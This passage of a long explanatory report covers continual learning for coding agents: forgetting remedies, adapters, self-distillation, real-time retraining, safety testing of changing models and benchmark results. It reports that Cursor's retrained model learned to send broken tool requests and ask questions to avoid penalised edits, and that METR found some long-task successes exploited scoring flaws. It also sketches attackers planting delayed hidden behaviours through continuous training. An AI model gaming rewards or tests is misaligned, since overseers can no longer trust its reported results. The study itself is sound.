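$L_B$ is the error on the new task, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $w^*_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of the old task. $F_i$ measures how much the old task depends on that weight. It comes from the Fisher information, which is large when a small change in the weight would change the model's predictions a lot. $\lambda$ sets how important keeping the old task is relative to learning the new one. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) explains that the penalty comes from an approximation of what the old task's data implied about the weights, so the method doesn't need that data again.

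In the example, task A depends only on the first weight, so $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 0$. The second weight can change freely, and training ends with the weights at 2 and 4, where the model gets both tasks right.

Large models rarely have weights that no other task uses. Suppose another old task made the second weight as important as the first, so that $F_2$ is also 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and the error measured as half the squared difference, training stops with the weights at about 3.33 and 1.33. The model then answers 4.67 on task B and 3.33 on task A, and both answers are wrong. With a larger $\lambda$, the model would retain more of task A but learn less of task B.

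Another remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Alternating between tasks A and B would also lead to 2 and 4. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that a model has to replay more and more as it gains experience. Developers also train models in several stages, and it is hard to choose old examples that preserve the results of every stage.

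### Training fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \alpha BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or one for every 256. The signal is usually the same as in pretraining, the error in predicting example text. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

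While the adapter is attached, though, it affects every input, so the model can still forget. Using one adapter for task after task brings back the problem from the two-weight example. *WeAct* (2026) describes an agent that can switch between several adapters as it works. Training a new adapter for calculating with code, with the others frozen, improved accuracy on science problems without lowering scores on two tests of existing abilities. The agent has to choose the right adapter for each task, much as it has to choose which note to open.

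Lin and colleagues tried a more selective update. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which one layer looks things up in a pool of a million memory slots, and each token reads only a few of them. The method trains the slots that a new fact uses heavily and that ordinary text seldom uses. It scores each slot as

$$\text{share of this batch's reads} \times \ln\frac{1{,}001}{n + 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of batches, out of 1,000 from general pretraining text, that also read the slot. A slot with 1% of the reads scores 0.046 if nine of the general batches used it and zero if all of them did. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

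In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another. To measure what it forgot, they tested it on separate general knowledge questions. When each method had taught it about the same amount, its score had fallen by 89% with training that could change all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory updates.

This is a large difference, but the model was small and the new material was isolated facts. The skill of finding a fault in a message queue is less likely than a trivia fact to fit in a few hundred slots. The model also had memory layers from the start, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports minimal forgetting after adding such layers to an existing model, whereas training all the weights badly damaged its arithmetic reasoning.

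### Moving knowledge from the context into the weights

A model can often do something with an example in front of it that it can't do without one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use this difference as a training signal in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). The same model plays two roles. As the teacher, it receives a question $x$ and an expert's demonstration $c$. As the student, it receives only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, by reducing

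$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the student's distribution over answers and $\pi$ is the teacher's. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they match.

The model forgets less because it learns from answers in its own style, so training has to change less of its existing behavior. When choosing the right software tool for a task, the model got 42% right alone and 100% right when shown a demonstration. The model shown a demonstration serves as the teacher, and its predictions were still about twice as close to the original model's as those of a model trained directly on the demonstrations.

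Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one skill after another. The model kept each skill as it learned the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a set of examples), each skill declined soon after training moved to the next. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as fine-tuning, and the model still lost some of its older abilities.

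They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended:

| How the model got the facts | Questions answered fully correctly |
|---|---|
| Training on the articles as text | 9% |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% |
| The right article in the context window | 91% |

Putting the article in the model's context still worked slightly better than any kind of training. The articles came to about 200,000 tokens, which was too much for this model's context window but would fill a fifth of a million-token one. The training method also depends on in-context learning. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, which couldn't make good use of the demonstrations, and its advantage over fine-tuning grew with larger models. For the same reason, it seems unlikely to teach concepts that Byrnes thinks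 a model can't learn from its context.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues describe SEAL, a system in which a language model generates its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes out some of its implications, and a training program fits an adapter to that text. The updated model then answers questions without the passage. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kinds of text that led to better answers.

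Accuracy was 32.7% before any update and only 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on study material generated by the model raised it to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after. When the model learned a series of passages, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. Each candidate set of study material took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate. The experiment used two rounds of 50 passages with five candidates each, so evaluating them one at a time would take between four and six hours. Every passage also needed a set of questions with known answers, which aren't available in ordinary work.

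Test-time training changes a model's weights while it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model predicts each next token in the text and adjusts some of its weights according to the error. Earlier training prepares the starting weights to learn quickly from these adjustments. At 128,000 tokens, the method was 2.7 times as fast as standard attention. The changes made by test-time training are usually temporary, so it helps a model handle a long session rather than remember earlier ones.

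*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) skips the training steps by using a second network, with 309 million weights, trained to read a document and produce a rank-8 adapter for it in less than a second. On a reading comprehension test, a model with the adapter and no document scored 82.5% as high as one with the document in its context. For a document of 128,000 tokens, the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, compared with more than 12 gigabytes for the text. The memory savings justify the lower score for background knowledge, but a programmer who needs the exact name of a setting would be better off with the document in context.

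| Method | What changes | Signal | Cost | Effect on earlier learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | A small adapter | Error on example text | 1/256 of the weights in the example above | 71% drop in Lin and colleagues' test |
| Sparse memory | 500 memory slots per update | Error on new facts | Needs a model with memory layers | 11% drop in the same test |
| Self-distillation | The model's weights | The model's own predictions when it sees a demonstration | 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning | Kept three skills, with some loss elsewhere |
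| SEAL | An adapter | Study material the model writes, judged by test questions | 30–45 seconds per candidate | Gradual decline |
| Test-time training | Some weights, while reading | The next token of the current text | Training steps during use | Changes are usually temporary |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A new adapter for each document | The document, through a second network | Under a second, once that network is trained | Original weights stay frozen |

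### Tests on real repositories

Most of these experiments used trivia, encyclopedia passages or exam questions. In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) used 604 Python projects. They removed the expected value from a line in a project's tests and asked a model to fill it in. For the messaging library, the line might check that the queue's capacity equals 1,000, and the model would have to supply that number.

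| Method, on projects included in training | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 46.8% |
| Original model with relevant files in its context | 48.0% |
| One adapter shared by all projects | 50.4% |
| A separate adapter for each project | 64.0% |
| Adapter generated from a summary of the project | 66.2% |

A separate adapter beat the shared one by 13.6 percentage points, which is good evidence that weights can hold something useful about a particular project. This may not be detailed knowledge, because the network that generated the adapters in the last row received only 2,048 numbers describing each project, too few to record thousands of individual settings. The network probably conveyed the project's general character and the kind of values its tests expect. The model was also small, with 1.5 billion weights, and gained very little from files in its context, whereas a leading model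 would make far better use of them.

Adapters go out of date just as notes do. An adapter made from a single snapshot of a project became much less useful when the questions came from the project's later history. Hotsko and colleagues built a version that updates the adapter after every recorded change. It answered 60.3% of questions correctly on projects it hadn't trained on, about 5 percentage points more than a shared adapter.

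The most relevant experiment for coding agents is *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which specialised an agent to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. A strong model, the teacher, starts from a randomly chosen function and a vague request, such as fixing some kind of bug there, and makes a change. It describes the change, then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. A program compares the two attempts line by line. If the second attempt contains six of the first attempt's ten changed lines, the overlap is 0.6, which would pass a threshold of 0.5. The student model trains on the records of the second attempts, so nobody has to write tests or tasks.

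After training on about 8,000 of these examples, a student with 32 billion weights matched its teacher on real Django issues. It didn't match the teacher when trained on twice as many examples from other projects. The whole process cost about $1,300, or 16 cents an example. That low cost weakens Patel's claim that training for one workplace's small tasks isn't worthwhile. A company might well pay $1,300 a few times a year to keep a model familiar with its messaging library.

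Shen and colleagues go further and claim that a small specialised model can outperform leading models on a team's own code, but matching the teacher doesn't show that. Django is also public and in nearly every model's training data, so the experiment is a poor substitute for a test on a private codebase. The examples contain only what the teacher could infer from the code. If the code doesn't record why the developer decided against returning an error when the queue was full, the small model can't learn the reason from 8,000 synthetic changes.

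These results partly contradict Goedecke, who writes that fine-tuning a model on a repository doesn't teach it how the repository works, and that interest in the idea largely faded after 2023. His evidence is a discussion thread and the fact that the major coding companies don't offer such a service. But he may be right about the obvious method, training on the files as text. That method failed for the disaster articles and for SEAL's passages, while training on many questions or tasks made from the material worked.

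None of these agents learned from its own work for a user. Dantuluri's *continualcode* describes a small prototype that does, by turning each of the user's corrections into a weight update. Its scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of separate programming problems, jumped early and then levelled off.

### Sutton and Javed on learning from experience

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks it is a mistake to train a model and then freeze it. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by Sequoia Capital, they argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and they conclude that the agent should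 keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

On this view, more training data from people can't solve the problem. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Someone would have to work out what data to generate for it, unless it could learn from its own flights. He also describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk, then learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. They replace knowledge that had held true for decades, as an agent must when the messaging library changes.

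Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His first remedy is to give each weight its own step size and have the system learn those sizes. In the two-weight example, if the first weight moves a hundredth as fast as the second, training on task B leaves the weights at about 2.04 and 3.96, and the model still does task A almost as well as before. The difficulty is that the system must learn which weights should move slowly, and must do so before the next task arrives.

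The second remedy is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating how to change each weight. A network begins with random weights, and training selects and develops the useful ones. Sutton says that training uses up this initial variety, after which the network struggles to learn anything very new. Continual backpropagation keeps adding units with fresh random weights, which ordinary training can then select and develop in the same way. Sutton and his collaborators published the method in *Nature*, with tests in which ordinary networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks over long sequences, while networks with the fresh units did not.

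The published evidence is mostly about whether a model can keep learning, and less about whether it retains what it learned. The tests used image recognition and simulated robots, not language models. Javed says nobody could simply apply the new methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. He expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks this is why the large companies won't try.

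Sutton finds it strange to expect expert ability from a system whose weights never change, but this part of his case looks weak after the results fixed-weight agents achieved in mathematics in 2026. The big world hypothesis is more persuasive when applied to a particular workplace, whose rules and history no training set contains. However, it shows only that an agent must keep taking in new information, which could be in its context rather than its weights.

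### Retraining by the developer

AI companies already update their models with what they learn from use, but they do it slowly and for everyone at once. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI trains its models continuously in the background, partly on what people do with ChatGPT and Codex, and releases a version from time to time. This retraining can teach a model about new public libraries, common mistakes and how people phrase requests. A team benefits when it switches to the new version.

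A shared model won't learn much about one company's code from its developer's next training run. Many companies don't let model developers train on their code, and a model that had memorised one customer's private code might reveal it to another. A codebase of ten million tokens would also be only about a millionth of the data used for Mellum 2. Goedecke compares this to trying to reshape a dune with a handful of sand. Shen and colleagues add that a company willing to share its code would still have to wait many months for the next training run, and the code would have changed by then.

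Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has shortened the wait for a new version of its model to as little as five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains the model, Composer, on users' reactions. The system collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts what users did into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. In a comparison between groups of users, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

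The training also taught Composer bad habits. At first, the system discarded examples with invalid tool requests, so the model learned to send a broken request when it was likely to fail a task. Later it avoided risky edits by replying to the user with questions, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

Javed considers Cursor's updates an inefficient kind of continual learning. He says that if he wants to teach the model something specific, he has to compete with 100,000 other people who want to teach it something else. The updates draw on many users because an update from one person's session could damage the rest of the model. Jackson and colleagues say they are "exploring" versions for particular organisations.

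As of early December 2026, no major AI developer appears to have announced a coding agent that updates its weights from a single team's work. The closest example is Trajectory, a start-up that works with companies such as the legal AI firm Harvey. According to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, Trajectory updates its customers' models once a week and hopes to do so daily. The models stay fixed between updates, and most of the customers are AI companies with many users, so the updates may still pool learning across users, only on a smaller scale. On 25 November, Zhang (2026), in *AI needs to start learning on the job*, still described current models as static. Zhang runs an AI company, Boltzbit, and so has a commercial interest in making this criticism.

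### Goedecke's practical obstacles

Goedecke thinks the hard part of continuous learning is making it automatic. Training runs get stuck or go in a bad direction, and people have to intervene. The same model trained on the same data can also turn out noticeably better or worse depending on its random start. Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests that a company can automate much of this work. But Cursor has automatic tests, a huge number of users and engineers who watch for strange behaviour, none of which a team of ten developers has for its own private copy of a model.

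Continuous training also gives attackers a new way to compromise an agent. They can already hide instructions in a web page and hope that an agent with the right access reads it. If the agent trained on what it read, an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour that appears months later, when the company has given the agent permission to make payments and nothing suspicious remains in its context.

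Upgrades are perhaps a more common problem. If a model spends six months learning a company's code and its developer then releases a much better model, the lessons remain in the old weights. An adapter may not fit the new model, because its matrices have to match the shapes of the ones it modifies. The company would have to choose between the better model and the one trained on its code, whereas it could give written notes to the new model right away. With the process in *SERA*, a team could generate the examples again and train the new model for another $1,300, but only if that model's weights are available to train.

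### Safety tests when the model keeps changing

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it would, for example, help with a cyberattack or deceive its users. Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (7 August 2026) that continual learning would undermine this testing, because these tests assume that people use the same model that passed them. If the model's weights change every day in response to millions of sessions, the results describe an earlier version. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk, had already warned that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single fixed model.

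Patel proposes monthly or quarterly inspections of AI companies instead of a special check before release. At Cursor's fastest pace, a model would have more than 400 versions in a quarter, so an inspector would see very few of them. It seems more useful to test each version automatically, as Cursor does for coding ability, and to add a slower, deeper examination whenever the weights differ greatly from those of the last version that passed. If every customer had a separate model, the number of tests would grow with the number of customers. Goedecke thinks keeping so many unique models safe would be practically impossible.

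Developers would also have to change how they train models to behave well. Patel knows of little research on keeping a model resistant to manipulation, or preserving its values, through constant updates. If a company pools what its models learn from different users, one user might plant something harmful that reaches everyone. He compares the problem to that of parents, who hope they have given their children enough sense to cope with the strange ideas they pick up.

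He uses all this to argue against writing safety regulation into law now, but that doesn't follow very directly. A law could require new tests after any substantial change to the weights, which would cover both the models of 2026 and ones that learn continually. His argument works mainly against rules that apply only at release.

Patel's other predictions are mostly commercial, and several would make careful testing harder. A company whose model learns from use would gain more from being ahead, because more users would give the model more experience to learn from. Patel notes that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it, and he expects such delays to become unacceptable once they mean four months of lost learning. Customers would find it harder to leave, since switching would be like dismissing an employee who knows the business. Developers might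 offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, or withhold their best models from those who refuse. He also expects models to become more varied as their experiences diverge.

Patel's last prediction is that large companies could more easily afford their own models than individuals could. A set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves many requests together, and Patel puts the best number for one large model, DeepSeek V3, at more than 2,400 at a time. A large company could send that many requests to its own updated copy, but an individual with a private copy might use computing power over 100 times less efficiently. Adapters would largely avoid this inefficiency because many customers can share the same underlying weights, but everything a team's model learned would have to fit in the adapter.

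## How current coding agents perform on unfamiliar code and long projects

The coding agents that companies use in late 2026 still have fixed weights while they work, so their record is a test of whether competent software development requires a system that keeps learning. If it does, these agents should do badly on unfamiliar material and get worse the longer a job lasts.

A low score isn't enough to confirm this, because agents also fail for reasons unrelated to learning. An experimenter could tell the reasons apart by changing one thing at a time:

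| Possible reason for a failure | What should then raise the score, with everything else the same |
|---|---|
| The agent lacked lessons from earlier work | Its own history or notes |
| It reasoned badly | A stronger model, also with fixed weights |
| The request was unclear | A more complete request |
| It couldn't reach something it needed | Documentation, logs, accounts or permission to run the program |

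Few studies make more than one of these comparisons. But developers replace their models every few months, and the new models also have fixed weights. A sharp rise in scores from one model to the next is therefore evidence that the lack of continual learning wasn't the main obstacle.

### Programming languages that models have rarely seen

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix reported bugs in public Python projects. The best score was about 2% in 2023 and nearly 80% on a human-checked version in November 2025. *The November Revolution*, by zeroshotpress, treats that month as the turning point for AI. Because the projects are public, a model's pretraining data may include the actual fixes, so a high score doesn't show how well the model would handle unfamiliar code.

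Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, avoid this problem by setting ordinary exercises in very unusual languages. They gave five models 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, to solve in five languages whose designers made them deliberately strange. In Brainfuck, for example, a program is a string of single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and raise or lower a cell by one. To print the letter A, a Python programmer writes `print("A")`. A Brainfuck programmer can write

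`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

The first eight plus signs set a counter to 8. The part in brackets repeats until the counter reaches zero, each time adding 8 to the next cell, which ends at 64. One more plus sign makes 65, the computer's code for A.

The problems are the same in every language, so if a model solves one in Python but fails in Brainfuck, the failure must come from the language rather than the algorithm. Models have had little training in languages like Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public projects labelled Python on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like play scripts.

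The models had the language's full documentation in the prompt but no web access. In some conditions they also received three solved examples, or could run their program and correct it for up to five rounds. The best results came from GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, a language whose commands sit on a two-dimensional grid:

| Condition | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 7 |
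| Documentation and up to five rounds of feedback | 9 |
| The same problems in Python, best models | 80 |

All the solved problems were among the 20 easiest. Across all models and languages, the three examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Eight separate attempts at each problem helped only a little, so bad luck doesn't explain most of the failures.

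In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models usually chose a suitable algorithm but made mistakes implementing it, such as moving one memory cell too far. In the three rarer languages, between 70% and 100% of programs failed before they started running. Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, although the documentation in the prompt explained that only spaces, tabs and line breaks count in that language.

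These results are good evidence for Byrnes's view of in-context learning, because the models' context contained all the necessary information and they still couldn't use it. Sharma and Chopra also cite an earlier experiment with Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Context seems to help more when the new material is close to what the model has already learned.

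These results are weaker evidence about learning on the job. Each problem was a fresh start, so the test couldn't have detected learning from one problem to the next. The languages are also hard by design, and few people could write a classic algorithm in Brainfuck after reading the manual without a lot of practice. There was no human group for comparison.

The models also had fewer tools than a coding agent normally has. A programmer who had to solve 80 problems in Brainfuck would probably write a Python program that translates a simpler language into Brainfuck, test it once, and use it for every problem. An agent with ordinary tools could try the same thing. That would be a sensible way to learn the language, and the knowledge would be stored in a program rather than in the model's weights.

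The newest of the five models date from early 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen greatly since then, so the Befunge-98 results may be a poor guide to current models. A company's private library is also usually much more like Pyth than like Brainfuck, because it is written in a familiar language and most of its functions have meaningful names.

### New library versions and private repositories

Code can also be unfamiliar for a more ordinary reason: a library changed after the model's training ended. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) tests this with invented changes to 54 functions from seven Python packages, such as a new option that alters what a function returns. Because the changes were invented, no model could have learned them in training. The benchmark has 670 programming problems that require the changed functions. The open-weight models tested could not make good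 use of the changes, even with the new documentation in the prompt.

Those models were small and are now very old, but the design is still useful because it separates two failures that look the same to a user. A model may lack information about the change, which documentation should fix, or it may be given that information and still write the old version it learned in training. The second failure would matter for the messaging library, where a model trained on thousands of ordinary queues might write code as if this one worked the same way.

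SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues released in 2025, includes a larger test of agents on unfamiliar code. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The 276 tasks in its commercial part come from 18 private start-up codebases, which are very unlikely to be in models' training data. People added missing requirements to the task descriptions, so agents are less likely to fail because a request was unclear. The agents could search the project's files as usual.

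| Model, 2025 | Public projects | Private projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% |

Both models did worse on the private code, by 5 and 8 percentage points. Familiarity with the public code raised their scores by roughly this much at most, and perhaps by less, because the start-ups' code could also be harder or less tidy. The models failed more than three-quarters of the tasks even on public projects, so unfamiliarity explains only the smaller part of their failures.

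That part shrank quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, another fixed-weight model, scored 56.8% on the public tasks. Some of the gain could come from newer models having been trained on these projects, so current scores on the private tasks would be better evidence. But the public score more than doubled within half a year without the models needing a way to learn on the job.

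### METR's time horizons

If the lack of continual learning is a serious handicap, it should show most on long tasks, where there is more to learn along the way. METR measures how long a task agents can complete by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks and then giving the same tasks to models. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. The models have no time limit and a generous token limit, so they fail only by submitting a wrong answer.

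METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours, the curve has the form

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person would take, and the model may finish much faster. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a three-hour task (odds of 4 to 1) and a 20% chance on a 48-hour task (odds of 1 to 4).

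GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. Its current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

If that trend had continued from Opus 4.6, the best models would have a horizon of about 60 hours by early December 2026, or about 45 and 90 hours at the ends of the interval. METR can't check this with its current tasks. In January it released a larger set (METR, 2026), and most of the new estimates for older models fell within the previous margins of error. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost everything in it. Metavert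 notes that METR lists no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

The estimates for the longest tasks have other problems. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curve. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes were illegitimate because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

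Still, these errors are far too small to explain a rise from 50 minutes to 12 hours in about a year. Every model on the curve had fixed weights, so an inability to learn on the job doesn't explain why agents couldn't do a day's work in 2025, at least on tasks like METR's.

Every model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, as the argument predicts, but so would that of a system that makes an occasional fatal mistake. If the chance of such a mistake is the same in every hour, a model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time will complete 24-hour tasks a quarter of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's data fitted this pattern fairly well, and that human success seemed to fall more slowly. People may be better at noticing and repairing their earlier mistakes, or they may get better at a task as they work on it, but we can't tell which from the success rates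 alone.

METR's tasks also require less knowledge of a particular project than ordinary work does. In the original 2025 study, Kwa, West and colleagues gave a few real issues from METR's own code to outside contractors, who needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The sample was very small, but this is one of the few direct measurements of how much experience with a codebase speeds up work. If the same ratio held in general, a task that takes an outsider 12 hours would take someone who knew the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon is therefore comparable to a good programmer who is new to the project, and the debate is mostly about whether it can learn the project as well as a maintainer does.

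### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured agents on its own employees' work, which does depend on private code and unwritten habits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by the time a person would need:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
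|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents in October were more likely to finish a four-to-eight-hour task than agents in March were to finish a task half as long. The success rate grew by a factor of 2.7 on the longer tasks and 2 on the shorter ones. If lack of learning were becoming the main obstacle, progress would probably stall first on the longer tasks.

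These are OpenAI's estimates of its own product, and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The researchers may have become better at picking suitable tasks or writing requests, which would raise the figures without any change in the agents. They may also have started assigning harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

Agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both kinds of work take place inside OpenAI, so an agent that starts each session without memory of the company is at a disadvantage in both. Monitoring has a fairly clear purpose, and an agent can read the numbers it needs from a screen. Code that runs a model for users has to be correct and fast on particular hardware, and fit systems that other teams are changing at the same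 time.

An engineer with two years on that system would know many things that the agent has to rediscover. Missing experience could therefore explain much of the gap, but so could the difficulty of reasoning about speed or a lack of access to the hardware needed for a realistic test. OpenAI could test this by giving the same agents a good record of past work on the serving code. If success rose from 25% to 50%, experience would clearly be important, but if it rose only to 28%, the engineers' other abilities would matter more.

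An agent without lasting knowledge has to rebuild it in every session, which also adds to the cost. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000. Nobody has published how much of this spending goes to rereading the same files.

### Proofs for 123 libraries and a market for freelance work

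Some very long jobs suit fixed-weight agents well. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had worked with Theorem, a partner company, to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library before the property was true. One proof, for a library used with RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

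Work of this kind used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. The libraries' proofs are much more limited, so the two aren't directly comparable, but many people would have considered even one of those proofs a long, specialised project.

Formal proof is unusually well suited to agents that retain no memory of earlier sessions. The property to prove is stated exactly, so there are no hidden requirements, and a program immediately accepts or rejects each step. Accepted steps stay valid, so a new session can continue from the proof file without knowing how the earlier steps were found. Success on long proofs shows that length alone doesn't defeat agents with fixed weights, but it is weaker evidence about projects where nobody can check the work for six months.

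The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work because it uses real freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measured how often people judged an agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

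The index covers animation, architecture and product design as well as software, so 41.3% is not a programming score. An agent can fail a project because a three-dimensional model looks wrong from the side. The index also doesn't test learning on the job very well, since a freelancer has no history with a new client either. It does show that agents became much better at completing unfamiliar commissions from start to finish, again without changing their weights during the work.

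### When agents keep extending their own code

In all of these tests, the agent's task ends when it submits its work. A developer usually has to keep working with the code, and a shortcut that saves an hour may add two days of work three months later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this by making them build on their own earlier code.

The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code, at first only Python files for exact text and simple patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designed its first version only for Python must rewrite a lot of its code, while one that separated the language-specific parts can add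 a language fairly easily.

Each request describes only what the program should do, not how to organise it, and the agent never gets the tests. The agent starts each stage in a fresh session, with the code from the previous stage but not the earlier conversation.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best:

| What the code had to pass | Stages passed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
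| Tests of behaviour that the request states or shows | 66.8% |
| All tests of the new request, including cases it doesn't spell out | 28.1% |
| All of those, plus the tests from every earlier stage | 14.8% |

The largest drop comes from cases that the request left the agent to work out, such as how to handle invalid input. An agent would catch more of these cases if it reasoned more carefully or if the request were clearer. The fall from 28.1% to 14.8% comes from earlier mistakes, since a bug at the second stage can make every later stage fail. It isn't obvious that fixing either drop requires continual learning.

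The scores are also low partly because Orlanski and colleagues removed any problem that leading agents could solve in one attempt. This makes differences between agents easier to see, but 14.8% isn't an estimate of how often agents succeed at ordinary requests.

The more original part of the study concerns the quality of the code. One measure, called structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. Each function has a mass of

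$$\text{mass} = \text{number of paths through the function} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}},$$

where the number of paths is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Erosion is the mass of all functions with more than ten paths, divided by the total. A program might have one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, which has a mass of 160, and ten small functions with four paths and 16 lines each, which also add up to 160. Its erosion is 50%. If the agent puts every new feature into the big function, erosion rises even though the tests may still pass.

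Erosion increased during 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, increased in 75.5%. In the code search example, one function grew to 117 lines, with separate branches for each kind of rule inside a single loop. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, although the agents were changing a smaller share of the code.

Orlanski and colleagues also examined 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was about twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the projects' code, and both measures rose several times faster per stage than in the projects' histories. The comparison is loose because the human projects served other purposes, and a recorded change to an established project may be much smaller than a request for a whole new feature. Public projects that lasted long enough to be worth studying are also probably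 better than average.

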